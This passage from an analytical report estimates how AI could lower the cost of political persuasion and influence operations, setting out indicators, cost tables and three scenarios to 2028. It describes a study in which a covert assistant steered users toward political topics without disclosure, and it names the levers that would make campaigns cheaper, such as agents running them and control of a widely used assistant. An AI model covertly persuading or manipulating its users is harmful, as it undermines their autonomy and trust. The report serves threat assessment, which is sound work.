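Behaviour should have its own row because it can differ from what people report. Wei and colleagues cite experiments that varied the emotional language or personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect whether they gave. AI can influence behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But that result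 compares AI with humans, so it doesn't belong in a row about tailoring.

If a conversation cost less than $1 and the full 5-point lasting effect held outside a survey, the cost per persuaded person would fall below $20, even if tailoring added nothing. No other threshold in the table would make as much difference to an ordinary operator. This one is also cheap to check, since Chen and colleagues' two advertising trials cost less than $500 together. A university could repeat them every year with a larger budget.

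Contracts would be a leading indicator if clients published them, but they tend to emerge through leaks and investigations long after the work has begun. A renewal would be stronger evidence than a first sale because it suggests that the client was satisfied.

The Category Four figure is weak evidence for now, because it comes from 11 operations that Anthropic chose for being notable. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 61%. A rise would also be better evidence of greater access to newspapers and broadcasters than of more tailoring.

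### Numbers that are easy to misread

The volume of AI content is the most tempting of the indicators that wouldn't show a change in the economics. It will almost certainly grow because text costs so little to produce, and that growth is consistent with every scenario, including one in which nobody reads the content.

The number of takedowns depends on the investigators as much as on the operators. If 100 operations are active every year and companies find 10 one year and 20 the next, takedowns double while the threat stays the same. A fall in takedowns could be bad news if operators have moved to open-weight models.

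Persuasion scores from survey experiments are a useful indicator, but they can rise a lot without making campaigns much cheaper if people still refuse to start a conversation. Falling prices for AI models are a weaker indicator, because generating a conversation already costs almost nothing.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below run to the end of 2028. Like the thresholds, they are judgements, not published forecasts. Each assumes an operator who spends $650 to recruit people for conversations in a small local vote and also pays the operation's fixed costs.

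| | Little change | Cheaper entry | Large fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one conversation | $3.68 | $3.68 | $0.50 |
| Lasting effect in surveys | 5 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Field discount (share of the effect remaining) | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain from tailoring | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Fixed costs | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| People persuaded | 4 | 4 | 78 |
| Cost per persuaded person, without fixed costs | $175 | $175 | $8 |
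| Cost per persuaded person, with fixed costs | $1,520 | $310 | $15 |

**If little changes**, operators will produce more material but face the same shortage of willing listeners, and running a campaign will still take about as much human work. The first signs would be new trials that find gains from tailoring of close to 5% and repeated advertising tests that still cost $3 to $4 per conversation. Exposed operations would still reach the most people through newspapers, radio stations and other established outlets.

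**Cheaper entry for small operators.** In this scenario, AI agents take over most of the work of running a campaign, while each conversation costs as much and persuades as well as before. This cuts fixed costs by $4,500, which lowers a small operator's total cost per persuaded person by about 80%. The same cut would save less than 1% for an operator who spends $650,000 on conversations, so the change mainly helps newcomers.

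The earliest sign of a change would probably be more operations run by one or two people, especially in languages and local disputes that earlier operators ignored. Vendors would cut their prices as clients found they could do the work themselves. Most of the new operations would stay in the lowest categories of the Breakout Scale, so the average category could fall even as the operations' total effect grew.

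**A large fall in cost per persuaded person** would require several improvements at once, and tailoring would contribute the least. Starting from $175, a 25% gain from tailoring would lower the cost only to $147, whereas a 50-cent conversation would lower it to $24. The 8-point lasting effect is the easiest improvement, since newer models may already achieve it. Together, the improvements would lower the cost to $8, which is about what Chen and colleagues' figures imply for an ordinary video advertisement that keeps 14% of its survey effect. A large fall might therefore make chatbots competitive with advertising, but not better.

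Conversations could become that cheap if an operator controlled or influenced an assistant that people already used and regularly discussed politics with. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives reasons to doubt this. The covert assistant brought up universal basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page, which helped raise the share of users to 60% by the end of the study.

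The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion changed their opinions no more than the third with the fewest, even though they had more persuasive conversations on average (1.87 compared with 0.78). Users of the covert assistant were also more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

In another, more successful test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, so the assistant could persuade people when they discussed the subject directly. The first sign of a large fall would be people choosing to have such discussions without payment, followed by a field trial that reproduced most of the survey effect.

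Cheaper entry seems the most likely of the three scenarios, at about 60%, because it needs only further progress with agents and some of it has already happened. Little change gets about 25%. A large fall gets the remaining 15%, because models are improving quickly and nobody knows much about the effects of months of conversation with an assistant that remembers its user. If conversations in a field trial cost less than $1 and kept most of their effect, the large fall would become the most likely scenario, whatever the trial's results on tailoring.
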